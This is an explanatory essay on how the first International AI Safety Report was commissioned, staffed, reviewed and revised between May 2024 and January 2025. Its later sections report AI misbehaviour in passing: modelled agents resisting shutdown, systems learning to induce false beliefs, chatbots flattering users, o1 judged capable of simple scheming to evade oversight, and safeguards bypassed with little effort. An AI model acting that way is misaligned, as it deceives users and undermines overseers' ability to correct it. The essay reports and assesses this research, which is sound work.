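# How the First International AI Safety Report Was Drafted, May 2024 to January 2025

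## The mandate and the interim report of May 2024

The International AI Safety Report surveys the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how developers might reduce that harm. Its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. An interim version of the first edition (the Interim Report) came out on 17 May 2024, and the full report followed on 29 January 2025. Both stem from a promise that some thirty governments made in November 2023.

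### What the countries agreed at Bletchley Park

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the countries attending agreed a joint text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It committed them to "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks of frontier AI, meaning systems that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The Declaration does not mention a report, but on the second day the countries agreed to support a survey with the working title "State of the Science".

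Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had proposed the idea the week before. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said he had modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. He argued that governments' shared understanding of AI had to keep pace with AI itself. Before and during the summit, people had pointed to a "fragmented and incomplete understanding of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and participants differed over which risks deserved priority.

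As host, the UK took responsibility for producing the survey, and its science ministry commissioned Bengio to chair it. He had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. Officials printed both credentials beside his name, presumably because the survey needed scientific standing and they wanted it to feed into the UN's own work on AI.

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited Bengio and a group of academics to summarising existing research and ruled out policy or regulatory recommendations. A panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise them, and the UK would provide the Secretariat. Their report had to come out before the next summit, which left about six months.

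The name took longer to settle. On 1 February 2024 the UK government replaced "State of the Science" with "International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety" in a press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The release also presented the Expert Advisory Panel, which had 32 members, one each for 30 countries, the EU and the UN. By May the title had changed again, to "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI". Officials were already using a shorter name, "International AI Safety Report", which is in the headline of the February press release. Governments also used it that May in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The short name became the full report's title in January 2025.

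### What counted as general-purpose AI

Bengio was commissioned to survey "frontier AI", but the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), covers a slightly different subject, general-purpose AI. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. A model here is the mathematical core, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and a system is the product around it, such as the ChatGPT app. A system counts as general-purpose if its core is a general-purpose model or a specialised model derived from one.

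The interim report's definition of general-purpose AI does not require a model to handle images or speech as well as text. A model's many tasks can also all lie in a single field, so the definition includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. The definition is much less demanding than that of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at almost every cognitive task. The interim report focused on systems at least as capable as the leading models of the time, which were GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

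The report's scope excluded narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, although the countries at Bletchley had included some narrow systems under "frontier". Bengio and his writers explained that they lacked time, and that general-purpose AI was advancing fastest and its risks were less well studied. They acknowledged that narrow AI can do serious damage, for instance through biased hiring decisions or car crashes. Much of their evidence on bias still concerns narrow tools such as facial recognition, and their discussion of biological misuse relies on specialised software for designing proteins.

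The interim report also left out military uses, on the grounds that other forums were dealing with autonomous weapons. It named benefits of AI but did not try to assess them comprehensively. It covered only technical methods for reducing risks, though it called political, legal and social measures equally important.

The interim report mostly followed the ban on policy recommendations. But its conclusion invoked the precautionary principle as grounds for an urgent need to broker consensus and spend resources on addressing the risks, which seems to go beyond summarizing the literature.

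### Six months' work, presented in Seoul

Seventy-five experts contributed, not counting the Chair: the 32 panel members, 26 senior advisers, 16 writers and a scientific lead. They had about six months from the commission to publication, and only three and a half from the day the government announced the panel. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* has some 40 pages of citations, as Bengio pointed out on his website. Not all of the sources had been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast for that. The writers relied instead on quality criteria, such as whether a work describes its methods clearly and discusses objections in good faith.

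Bengio delivered the Interim Report at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, five days after publication. In the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU "note" its publication and look forward to the final version, but do not endorse its findings. China had a member on the advisory panel and sent a delegation to Seoul, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it among the signatories.

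The UK government's launch announcement, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, presented the report as showing what AI could do if governments and societies failed to deepen their cooperation on safety. This oversold the report, because its writers had no mandate to evaluate policy and said little about cooperation between governments.

The interim report mattered to the full report because it provided a complete text to build on. Its chapters covered capabilities, methods of assessment, risks and technical mitigations, and described the state of knowledge in May 2024.

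### Capabilities, and the dispute over pace

Most experts agreed at the time that general-purpose AI could hold a fluent conversation, write short programs and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science. Most also agreed that it could not do useful household work through a robot, reliably avoid false statements or develop entirely novel complex ideas.

Many researchers credited the recent gains mainly to scaling, which means training models with more data and more computing power ("compute"). Bengio and his writers collected estimates that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year and the datasets 2.5-fold. Better algorithms were also making each unit of compute go 1.5 to 3 times further every year. The writers projected that, if these trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would be trained with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest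 models published in 2023. That projection extends the existing trend, since growth of fourfold a year for three years gives a factor of 64. Shortages of data, chips, capital or electricity could interrupt the trend.

It was uncertain whether more compute would keep making models more capable. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the resources that go into a language model and its accuracy at predicting the next word or fragment of text. These are curves fitted to past measurements, with no mathematical guarantee that they hold beyond the measured range. They also describe overall performance, and it was unclear whether anyone could predict well in advance when a particular skill would appear.

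Experts disagreed about the pace of progress, mostly over how to interpret past results. Some researchers took rising test scores as real advances in understanding and reasoning. They thought that much more compute, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could lead to systems that perform at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. Sceptics answered that deep learning, the technique behind all these systems, lacks causal reasoning, common sense and a flexible model of the world, and that scaling up alone will not provide them. If the sceptics are right, human-level performance will require conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and unpredictable.

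Test results did not settle the disagreement over how fast AI would progress. GPT-4 seemed to score 42.5% on MATH, a set of maths problems, and later work with the same model raised that to 84.3%, close to expert human testers. The improvement was weaker evidence for the optimists than it looks, because developers had sometimes accidentally trained models on test answers, and models had strange gaps. A model that had learned the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" would not automatically be able to say who the ninth Chancellor was. The writers recorded expert support for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress, and did not pick a side.

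### What testing could establish

The interim report's chapter on assessment covers case studies, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), audits, and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Most of these methods consist of trying some inputs and examining the outputs, and the report calls them spot checks. Testers learn much less from finding no fault than from finding one, because millions of users will later try things that no tester thought of.

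Comparisons with people were also unreliable. The "human performance" figure that researchers cite for ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, came from one graduate student.

The alternative is to look inside the model and work out how it produces its outputs. Research on this was young, and different techniques often gave conflicting explanations of the same output. Companies also often would not give outside auditors the access to models, or the information about training data, needed for a rigorous check.

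### Three classes of risk

The longest chapter sorts the risks by where the harm comes from:

- Malicious use: fake content that hurts individuals, disinformation, cyber attacks, and the misuse of science, above all biology.
- Malfunctions: products that do not work as their users expect, bias, and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: disruption of the labour market, the global "AI divide", market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement.

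The writers also listed eleven cross-cutting factors that make several risks worse. Seven are technical, such as developers' poor understanding of how their own models work. Four are societal, such as competition that rewards quick releases over careful ones.

The strength of the evidence varied widely between risks. Scams, non-consensual deepfake pornography and biased outputs were already doing harm. In cyber security, AI systems had hacked a highly insecure website on their own, but the interim report found no substantial evidence that they could automate sophisticated attacks. In biology, the few existing studies gave no clear sign that AI helped a malicious person obtain pathogens any more than the internet did. Nobody had yet studied whether it helped with hands-on laboratory work, which accounts for much of the difficulty. One estimate was that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced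 economies. Many economists expected new jobs to make up for the lost ones, partly or completely, but others thought jobs might disappear faster than new ones were created.

Experts were furthest apart on loss of control, the scenario in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems even when they are clearly causing harm. They broadly agreed that the systems of May 2024 were too limited to pose this risk. Some thought the scenario was implausible with future systems, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

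Part of the case for concern came from mathematical models of idealised agents that plan ahead in pursuit of a goal. Many of these agents resist being switched off, because an agent that is off cannot reach its goal. The main objection is that most of this work assumes a goal picked at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. In a few case studies, AI systems had also learned, unprompted, to induce false beliefs in others because it served a goal, but this evidence is little more than suggestive. Because there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood, the writers relied on expert opinion and warned that it cannot replace research.

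They also suggested that views on the gravest risks differ because people have different expectations about how fast capabilities will grow, what society will do to limit the risks, and how well that will work.

### No quantitative guarantees

The mitigation chapter describes many partial remedies. Developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, but people don't always prefer the answers that benefit them, and widely used chatbots had learned to tell users what they wanted to hear. Developers also train models to withstand attacks by showing them examples, but attackers could usually find new attacks with low to moderate effort. Invisible watermarks can mark content as AI-generated, but they can be removed. Because each method can fail, Bengio and his writers suggested combining several.

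The interim report found that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. It gave the example of nuclear power, where some regulators require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Nobody could produce a defensible figure of this kind for an AI model, whether high or low, so the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of danger. Some researchers hoped to design systems with mathematically provable limits on their behaviour, but they could not yet do this for general-purpose models.

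The interim report did not assess whether AI might help people misuse chemical, radiological or nuclear materials, citing insufficient scientific work. It also gave no detailed account of the advantages and disadvantages of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. One panel member's objection to the overall tone was printed at the back, and Bengio listed improvements he wanted in the full report. He wrote in his closing note that the short timetable had forced difficult decisions about procedure and scope, "leaving many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly".

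## How the full report was written and reviewed

To turn the interim text into a full report, Bengio enlarged the team and opened the drafts to outside reviewers, including some companies whose products the report assesses. The rules about who could make which decisions did not change.

### The 96 contributors

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 96 contributors, a number rounded up to 100 in publicity. That count includes Bengio, but the interim report's count of 75 does not, so the group grew by 20.

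| Role | Interim report | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 33 |
| Scientific lead | 1 | 1 |
| Lead writer | 1 | 1 |
| Other writers | 15 | 28 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Total | 76 | 96 |

Most of the growth was in the writing group, where thirteen people joined and nobody left. The newcomers included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book sceptical of many claims about AI, and Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University, known for research on the energy used to train language models. Bengio had promised in the interim report that the next version would cover the environment in more detail, so Strubell may have been appointed to fill that gap.

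Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a think tank, remained lead writer, and Sören Mindermann of Mila remained scientific lead. Seventeen of the 28 other writers worked at universities, 12 of them in the United States. Most of the rest came from research institutes and think tanks, and none listed a developer of leading AI models as their employer.

Seven senior advisers joined and one, Paul Christiano, left for a post at the US AI Safety Institute. The newcomers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expected only modest productivity gains from AI over the next decade. Both won Nobel prizes in October 2024, while the work was under way. Pascale Fung moved to Meta and Olubayo Adekanmbi to EqualyzAI, but both gave their advice before taking those jobs, according to the list of advisers.

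The panel gained one seat, for Jerry Sheehan of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Kenya and the UK changed their nominees. About half of the 33 members worked for ministries or other public authorities, and many of the others were academics. Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony.

Bengio names ten people in the Secretariat, who are not counted among the 96. Eight were at the UK AI Safety Institute and two at Mila. They handled the recruitment of writers, convened the panel, collated its comments and coordinated the edits that followed. They also advised Bengio on whom to appoint and on how to make the text suitable for policymakers.

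### Who had the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures dated 1 February 2024, sets out the rules. It gave Bengio the final decision on the report's scope, the writing group's membership and the content, including the wording. He also appointed the senior advisers, whose job was to give the writers direction and support.

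The panel advised Bengio, who chaired its meetings. It had to meet at least twice during the development of each version, and its members commented on drafts. If they disagreed about the content, Bengio and the Secretariat were to look for a consensus. If the meetings did not produce one, Bengio decided, so no government's nominee could block a sentence. The Secretariat then sent members a near-final version, and any who still disagreed could have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

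Sources differ on who made these rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (August 2024) that the UK had set the procedures unilaterally and given the Chair full editorial control. Their paper came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the University of Oxford. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official web page for the full report, says the Chair and the panel agreed on the procedures.

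Both accounts could be true. The government published the rules on the day it announced the panel, so British officials probably drafted them and the members accepted them, before or after that date. The critics also knew the process well. Claire Dennis, one of the paper's two lead authors, appears in the full report's Secretariat, and Kwan Yee Ng, another author, was a writer on both versions. (The paper cautions that its many authors do not all agree with every point.)

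### Ireland's two objections

The interim report shows how the procedure for disagreements worked. At the back, Bengio recorded two views from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, who was then at Science Foundation Ireland. No other panel member had views printed there.

Seoighe's first objection was that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but he thought the language could give readers the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

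The second was a request for future versions. Seoighe wanted an assessment of how generative AI affects society, for example education, the information people receive and democratic processes. The assessment was to cover the range of regulations that might reduce the risks, as well as technical solutions. He also asked for a discussion of human rights assessments carried out before developers build and deploy a system, and called their absence a significant omission.

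Meeting the request for regulatory approaches risked breaking the ban on policy recommendations, although a survey can describe the available regulations without recommending any. Bengio did not act on the request in the chapter on mitigation, which is still titled "Technical approaches to risk management" in the full report.

Seoighe did not get the changes he wanted, but readers could see that one government's nominee found the text too gloomy, and why. Other members seem to have had more success. Yi Zeng, China's nominee, said in the UK government's May 2024 press release that his major suggestions had gone into the report "at different levels".

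The full report's contents page lists no section for differing views, though the rules also allowed them in footnotes. The report has no page like the earlier one containing Seoighe's objections. The revisions may have satisfied the panel, or members who still had objections may have preferred not to record them. In the opening pages, all 96 people jointly state that they still disagree on several questions, "minor and major", but they do not say who disagreed with whom.

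### How the IPCC does it

Sunak had taken the IPCC as his model, and the UK government's press release for the full report, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, repeated the comparison. The two bodies have a similar task but give governments different amounts of power over the text.

In the IPCC, scientists write a long assessment of the published literature, with a summary for policymakers. According to Pouget and colleagues, representatives of 195 member states must approve that summary line by line. Governments are also involved much earlier, when they help select the experts and set the scope. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading machine-learning conference take on similar work, attributes the IPCC's credibility to this early involvement and to several rounds of external review.

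Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later. Pouget and colleagues argue that the negotiation is politically valuable in itself, because the officials who take part also work on national policy and in other international forums. But a full cycle usually takes five to seven years, whereas Bengio's team produced two versions in about fifteen months. Government approval can also weaken the findings, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

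Under Bengio's rules, no government could weaken a finding by withholding its approval. But governments also had less reason to feel bound by the result, and nobody could overrule the Chair if his judgement was wrong. The checks on him were that dissent could be printed and that dozens of well-known researchers had put their names to the report. Being named commits them to little, though, because according to the disclaimer at the front, the report does not represent the views of any individual contributor or of Bengio.

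By July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel's membership included the expectation that members would share and promote the findings in their own countries, which government nominees could do without having approved the text.

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single process could be fast, scientifically independent and politically binding. They proposed both a slower UN report, written with deep involvement from member states, and an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, led by independent scientists. The annual report would be similar to the one Bengio was already leading, but they wanted it to include more countries and have a permanent host institution.

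### Bringing in companies and civil society

For the interim report, Bengio took input only from the writers, the senior advisers and outside experts he needed on particular sections, including a handful of civil society organisations. To avoid conflicts of interest, he did not take comments from private-sector representatives, but the writers cited company research freely. Company papers and announcements carry an asterisk in the reference list.

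The exclusion was not quite complete, because Kitano of Sony was already on the panel as Japan's nominee. The rules let governments choose their nominees.

Bengio reversed the policy once the interim report was out. He explained in his closing note that companies had driven most of the recent advances in AI and were also researching its risks, and that civil society organisations had been crucial to understanding those risks. He invited both to email evidence to the Secretariat. This gave the writers access to people who know how the leading systems are built, but it also opened the report to comments from firms with a financial interest in the conclusions.

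The full report still relied on published evidence despite the invitation. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that much of the latest data on what AI systems can do is proprietary, and that the process had no way to use proprietary or classified material. A company could alert the writers to papers they had misread or missed, but the writers could not use unpublished test results as a source.

In the full report, Bengio names 33 organisations that reviewed it, 19 under civil society and 14 under industry. The "civil society" label is loose, covering think tanks such as RAND and the Ada Lovelace Institute, campaigning and advisory groups such as SaferAI and The Future Society, the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences), and Australia's Temporary AI Expert Group, which the Australian government appointed.

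The companies included several developers of leading models: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and the Chinese company Zhipu. The others ranged from IBM, the consultancy Deloitte and the picture library Shutterstock to small firms such as Lelapa AI in South Africa. OpenAI is not among them, although its GPT-4 and ChatGPT are the report's standard examples of a model and a system. The Secretariat may not have asked OpenAI, or OpenAI may have declined or not replied.

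The reviewers were unevenly spread across countries. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) counts four Australian contributors among them, and two other reviewers were Israeli. Panel members may have passed the invitation on within their own countries. Bronwyn Fox, Australia's nominee, had said in May 2024 that she hoped future reports would give more space to First Nations peoples, and one of the four Australian reviewers was Old Ways New, an Indigenous-owned consultancy.

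Some reviewing organisations also employed people who worked on the report. Among the writers, Sam Manning was at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Vasilios Mavroudis was at the Alan Turing Institute. Jane Munga, a senior adviser, was at the Carnegie Endowment. This overlap makes the outside review somewhat less external than a list of 33 organisations suggests, though it is hard to avoid in a small field, and colleagues can still be severe critics.

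Feedback from academics is less well documented. Bengio mentions comments from scientists after the Seoul summit, but there is no list of academic reviewers like the other two. A short note of special thanks names six individuals, including the philosopher Shannon Vallor, as well as Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation where Kwan Yee Ng worked.

Neither the official web page for the full report nor the report's contents page lists any record of review comments or the writers' replies. The UK government says only that the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed". An outsider therefore can't tell what Anthropic or Meta asked for, or whether they got it. This is in tension with the first of the February 2024 principles, that the process should be "open and publicly known".

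### Did companies or governments influence the text?

On the same web page, the UK government states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content".

The formal arrangements largely support this. Bengio could reject any comment, and he chose the writers, none of whom listed a ministry or a leading AI developer as an employer. In his foreword he thanked the UK government for agreeing that the writers should have complete independence. There is evidence that this independence was real: when Ireland's nominee objected to the tone of the interim report, Bengio published it anyway, with the complaint attached.

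Taken literally, though, the statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. In the full report, Bengio writes that feedback from companies, policymakers and others "strongly informed" the text, and that the industry and civil society reviewers made it more comprehensive, which is itself an influence on the content. The panel had even more influence. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked the panel's members for initially shaping the scope and later commenting on the full draft, and about half of those members worked for public authorities.

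The UK's AI Safety Institute supplied most of the Secretariat, which advised on appointments and coordinated the edits. The institute also does AI safety research, so its staff were helping to run a survey of their own field. The British panel member for the full report, Chris Johnson, was chief scientific adviser at the ministry that had commissioned it. UK officials therefore had many opportunities to influence the text without giving an order, though none of this shows that they distorted a finding.

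In my view, neither companies nor governments could dictate the wording, but both influenced it by design. In the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio (2026) said more narrowly that the panel had provided "technical feedback only". That is easier to defend than a claim of no influence at all.

### From the first comments to publication

The rules of February 2024 called for the first version in the second quarter of 2024 and the second version in the last quarter. Bengio met the first deadline. By May the second deadline was already slipping, and the UK government's press release gave two dates for the final report, the end of 2024 and "in time for" the next summit, which France was to host. Bengio mentioned only the summit on his website, and it was due in February 2025.

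The public heard little about the drafting that autumn, but Bengio and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila presented the draft to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD's meeting summary (2025), the team had "recently" collected the feedback from civil society and industry. The main findings they presented closely matched those of the interim report.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the group's three co-chairs, was also one of Bengio's senior advisers. The participants reacted warmly. They asked when it is appropriate to release AI systems openly, given that openness can conflict with safety, and thought this had to be judged case by case. Open-weight models were also among the topics Bengio's team was adding to the full report. Some participants wanted reports on the science to be clearly separate from reports on policy responses,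 a separation that was already part of Bengio's mandate.

The writing period ended three weeks later. The contributors considered only evidence published before 5 December 2024. This gave them a little over six months after the interim report, about as long as they had spent producing it. The full report came out on 29 January 2025, four weeks after the original deadline and eight weeks after the evidence cut-off. Results that appeared in those eight weeks, including OpenAI's first test scores for its o3 model, came too late for the main text.

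## What changed between the interim and the full report

At the end of the interim report, Bengio wrote that he hoped the next version would draw on more research, be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were, and give more nuanced and concise assessments. He also wanted it to say more about the global AI divide and the environment, and to explain more clearly which kinds of AI it covered. Eight months later, he and his writers had made most of these improvements, though unevenly.

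### The Chair's list

The text from introduction to conclusion grew from 68 pages in the interim report to 189 in the full report. The number of references rose from about 860 to about 1,370.

| Topic | Interim report (pages) | Full report (pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 1 | 11 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 10 |
| Biological (and chemical) misuse | 2 | 9 |
| Labour market | 3 | 9 |
| Open-weight models | none | 8 |
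| Cyber attacks | 1 | 7 |
| AI divide | 1 | 4 |

Coverage of the environment grew the most. The interim report's summary dealt with energy, carbon emissions and water, and the full report adds raw materials and the ways AI applications can help or harm sustainability efforts. The chapter on capabilities also covers energy, citing a projection that AI computation would use about as much electricity as Austria or Finland by 2026.

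The section on the AI divide grew only a little faster than the report as a whole. Its new title, "Global AI R&D divide", is narrower than what Bengio had asked for in May 2024, when he described a divide that stops people around the world from enjoying AI's benefits equally. The full report defines the divide as a gap in research and development, which is concentrated in a few Western countries and China, largely because poorer countries lack access to expensive computing power. But a country can use AI widely and benefit from it without being able to train a leading model.

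The full report indicates how strong its evidence is in some places but not in others. The interim report's summary called harm from AI-generated fake content "relatively well-documented". The full report is more careful, saying that anecdotal reports are common but that there are no reliable statistics on how often the harm occurs. It also acknowledges that direct studies of the AI market are lacking, so its claim that competition leads AI companies to spend too little on safety relies on economic theory and on other industries, such as early commercial aviation. Elsewhere it lists many citations without indicating which are the strongest, including 34 in one sentence on how easily users get around models' safeguards.

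The full report tidied the definition of general-purpose AI but changed it little. It replaced a clause about systems built on specialised models with a statement that a general-purpose model still counts as one after it is adapted to a narrower set of tasks. It also explained that adapting a model means training it further on a small dataset, prompting it in particular ways, or building it into a larger system. A more substantial change is that the full report covers chemical weapons, which the interim report had set aside for lack of research.

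### A structure for policymakers

The interim report had a separate chapter on assessment methods before the risks. The full report moves this material into the chapter on risk management, which makes it easier to see why the weaknesses of testing matter. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers by risk, and many leading companies have promised safeguards in proportion to the risks they find. Yet Bengio and his writers found no fully validated method for assessing how likely or how severe the harms are. AI developers also tend to test a model after building it, whereas engineers in other safety-critical fields analyse what could go wrong before they finish the design.

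The full report moved the interim report's cross-cutting risk factors into the same chapter and recast them as ten general challenges for risk management and policymaking. It also added a long table of methods, many borrowed from other industries. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Makers of aircraft and railway equipment already have to produce safety cases.

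Most sections of the full report also state what has changed since May 2024, where the main gaps in the evidence are, and what challenges policymakers face. These additions make the report much easier to use, but they bring it closer to giving advice. For example, the report explains that nobody can enforce watermarking on open-weight language models because users can remove the watermarks, a technical fact with an obvious implication for legislators. It also makes a very mild recommendation that policymakers "should seek more evidence from real-world applications".

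The opening pages are also a little more positive. They now include a statement that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, and a warning against fatalism, perhaps in response to Ireland's complaint about the tone.

### Open-weight models and marginal risk

The full report adds a discussion of open-weight models, which the interim report lacked. It first distinguishes them from open-source models, since people often confuse the two. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or "weights", are public. It is open source only if it also has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. There are several options between complete secrecy and complete openness, such as letting customers use a model through an app or send it requests from their own software.

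One argument for publishing a model's weights is the cost of training. One estimate put the computing bill for Google's Gemini at $191 million, more than most universities and many countries can afford. If a developer publishes the weights, speakers of a minority language can adapt the model to their needs, and many more researchers can search it for flaws. But malicious users can also remove its safeguards. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models of 2024, fit on a USB stick, and a developer cannot recall copies after publishing them.

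The full International AI Safety Report described a new "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. Marginal risk is how much releasing a model increases a risk compared with alternatives such as closed models or an internet search. Researchers estimate it with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the alternative.

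The results depend on the type of harm. In an early study of chatbots from 2023, people with only internet access found information relevant to biological weapons at about the same rate as people who also had a chatbot, which suggests a low marginal risk. Several studies of image generators, however, found that the open release of models such as Stable Diffusion had led to a significant increase in sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented.

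The main objection to using marginal risk is that the baseline moves. If each of ten successive models raises some risk by 5% compared with the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the total risk rises by 63%. The writers call this the "boiling frog" problem, and they answer that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will tolerate.

The experts agreed on which question to ask, but most research on open models had not addressed it. The economic evidence was also incomplete. Open release probably increases competition among firms that build applications, but nobody knew whether it weakens or strengthens the companies that develop the underlying models.

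### New evidence on capabilities and misuse

The interim report had found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyber attacks. By December 2024, researchers had built systems that found and exploited some software vulnerabilities on their own, and AI had, with human help, discovered a previously unknown vulnerability in widely used software. These results are progress towards automating sophisticated attacks, but they do not show that attackers will gain an advantage over defenders, who can use the same tools to find and repair flaws.

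The evidence on biology also changed. In new experiments, an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access did. One major AI company then raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". This evidence is limited because anyone trying to make a weapon from such a plan would still need considerable resources and expertise. The rating was also the company's own judgement, which outsiders struggle to check because much of the relevant research is classified.

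General capabilities improved quickly over the same months. On SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix bugs and do other software engineering, the top score rose from 26% to 42% after the interim report, having been 2% in October 2023. AI agents, which plan and act with little human oversight, also beat expert engineers at AI research tasks when both had two hours or less, but the engineers did better when they had eight hours.

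Part of this progress came from inference scaling, or letting a trained model use more computation on each problem. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It scored 94.8% on the MATH test, compared with 84.3% for the best GPT-4 result in the interim report. Developers now had another way to improve models, even if training larger ones brought diminishing returns.

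### "Slow to extremely rapid"

None of this changed the headline forecast, which still ranged from slow to extremely rapid progress.

The interim report's summary gave some idea of how strongly experts held their views. Some thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The full report's key findings say only that advances "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid". But the chapter behind those findings goes further than the interim report by stating that the available evidence, as well as expert opinion, supports each of these possibilities.

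No single forecast had enough support for a government to rely on, so it would be unwise to prepare for only one speed of AI progress.

But the chapter does not define "slow" or "rapid", give a probability for either, or report how many experts expected each, so readers cannot tell whether nine in ten experts expected rapid progress or only one in ten. The claim would also be very hard to prove wrong, since almost any later outcome would fall within the range.

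The unchanged range also hides changes in the evidence. For training compute at the end of 2026, the full report gives only the upper end of the interim report's projection, about 100 times the level of 2023's largest models, and adds that growth to 10,000 times by 2030 looks technically feasible. Together with inference scaling, this surely made slow progress somewhat less likely than it had seemed in May. There was still a case for keeping the range, because there was no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress and a precise probability might have suggested knowledge that nobody had.

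### Loss of control, reworded

The passages on loss of control changed more. Both versions report the same three-way split among experts, but the interim report describes the middle group as seeing a "low-likelihood" risk, and the full report a "modest-likelihood" one. The change is small, but policymakers may well read "modest" as higher than "low". The full report does not say whether opinion had shifted or the new wording was simply a better description of it.

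The larger improvement is in how the full report explains loss of control. It now distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop supervising them properly, from active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human oversight. It then splits the active kind into two questions: whether future systems will be able to undermine control, and whether those that can would do so, either because somebody designed them to or because of a technical fault.

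The answer to the first question depends on the pace of progress. According to the report, if progress is extremely rapid, it can't be ruled out that AI will gain the necessary capabilities within several years, but if progress is slower, this is unlikely. This is more useful than a list of three opinions because readers can see how a view about the pace of progress leads to a view about the risk.

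An outside organisation tested o1 for OpenAI and concluded that it had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", meaning pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. This was new evidence about what o1 could do, but much weaker evidence about what it would do in ordinary use, since a system may rarely or never use an ability it has. Experts still agreed that existing systems could not escape human control.

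The conclusion changed in a similar way. The interim report of May 2024 reported no consensus on how likely the gravest risks were or when they might occur. The full report stated that some experts thought these risks were decades away, while others thought AI could seriously endanger public safety within a few years.

### The evidence dilemma

If experts disagree by decades, should governments act now or wait until they know more? The interim report had noted that regulation might lag behind technology. In the full report the writers turned this into an argument and named it the "evidence dilemma". It goes roughly like this:

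1. AI sometimes advances suddenly, so some risks can emerge in leaps. Cheating in education with general-purpose AI went from negligible to widespread within a year.
2. The faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage after the fact, and the more valuable preparation becomes.
3. While the evidence is incomplete, however, nobody can be sure whether the risk will emerge, or even whether it already has.
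4. Early measures may therefore prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

The cheating example supports the first step but not the last. Cheating surprised schools, but they could still change their exams afterwards. Open-weight models are a better example of an irreversible mistake, because a developer who discovers a dangerous capability after release cannot take the model back.

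The first step is also open to objection, because the chapter on capabilities describes sudden, broad improvements in AI algorithms as rare, though impossible to rule out. If capabilities usually grow more steadily, governments may have more warning than the dilemma implies. But a risk can grow suddenly even when the technology does not, because people can adopt a new product very quickly. ChatGPT had over 100 million users within two months of its launch, which probably explains the spread of cheating better than any sudden technical advance. Test scores can jump too, as OpenAI's o3 results showed soon after the evidence cut-off.

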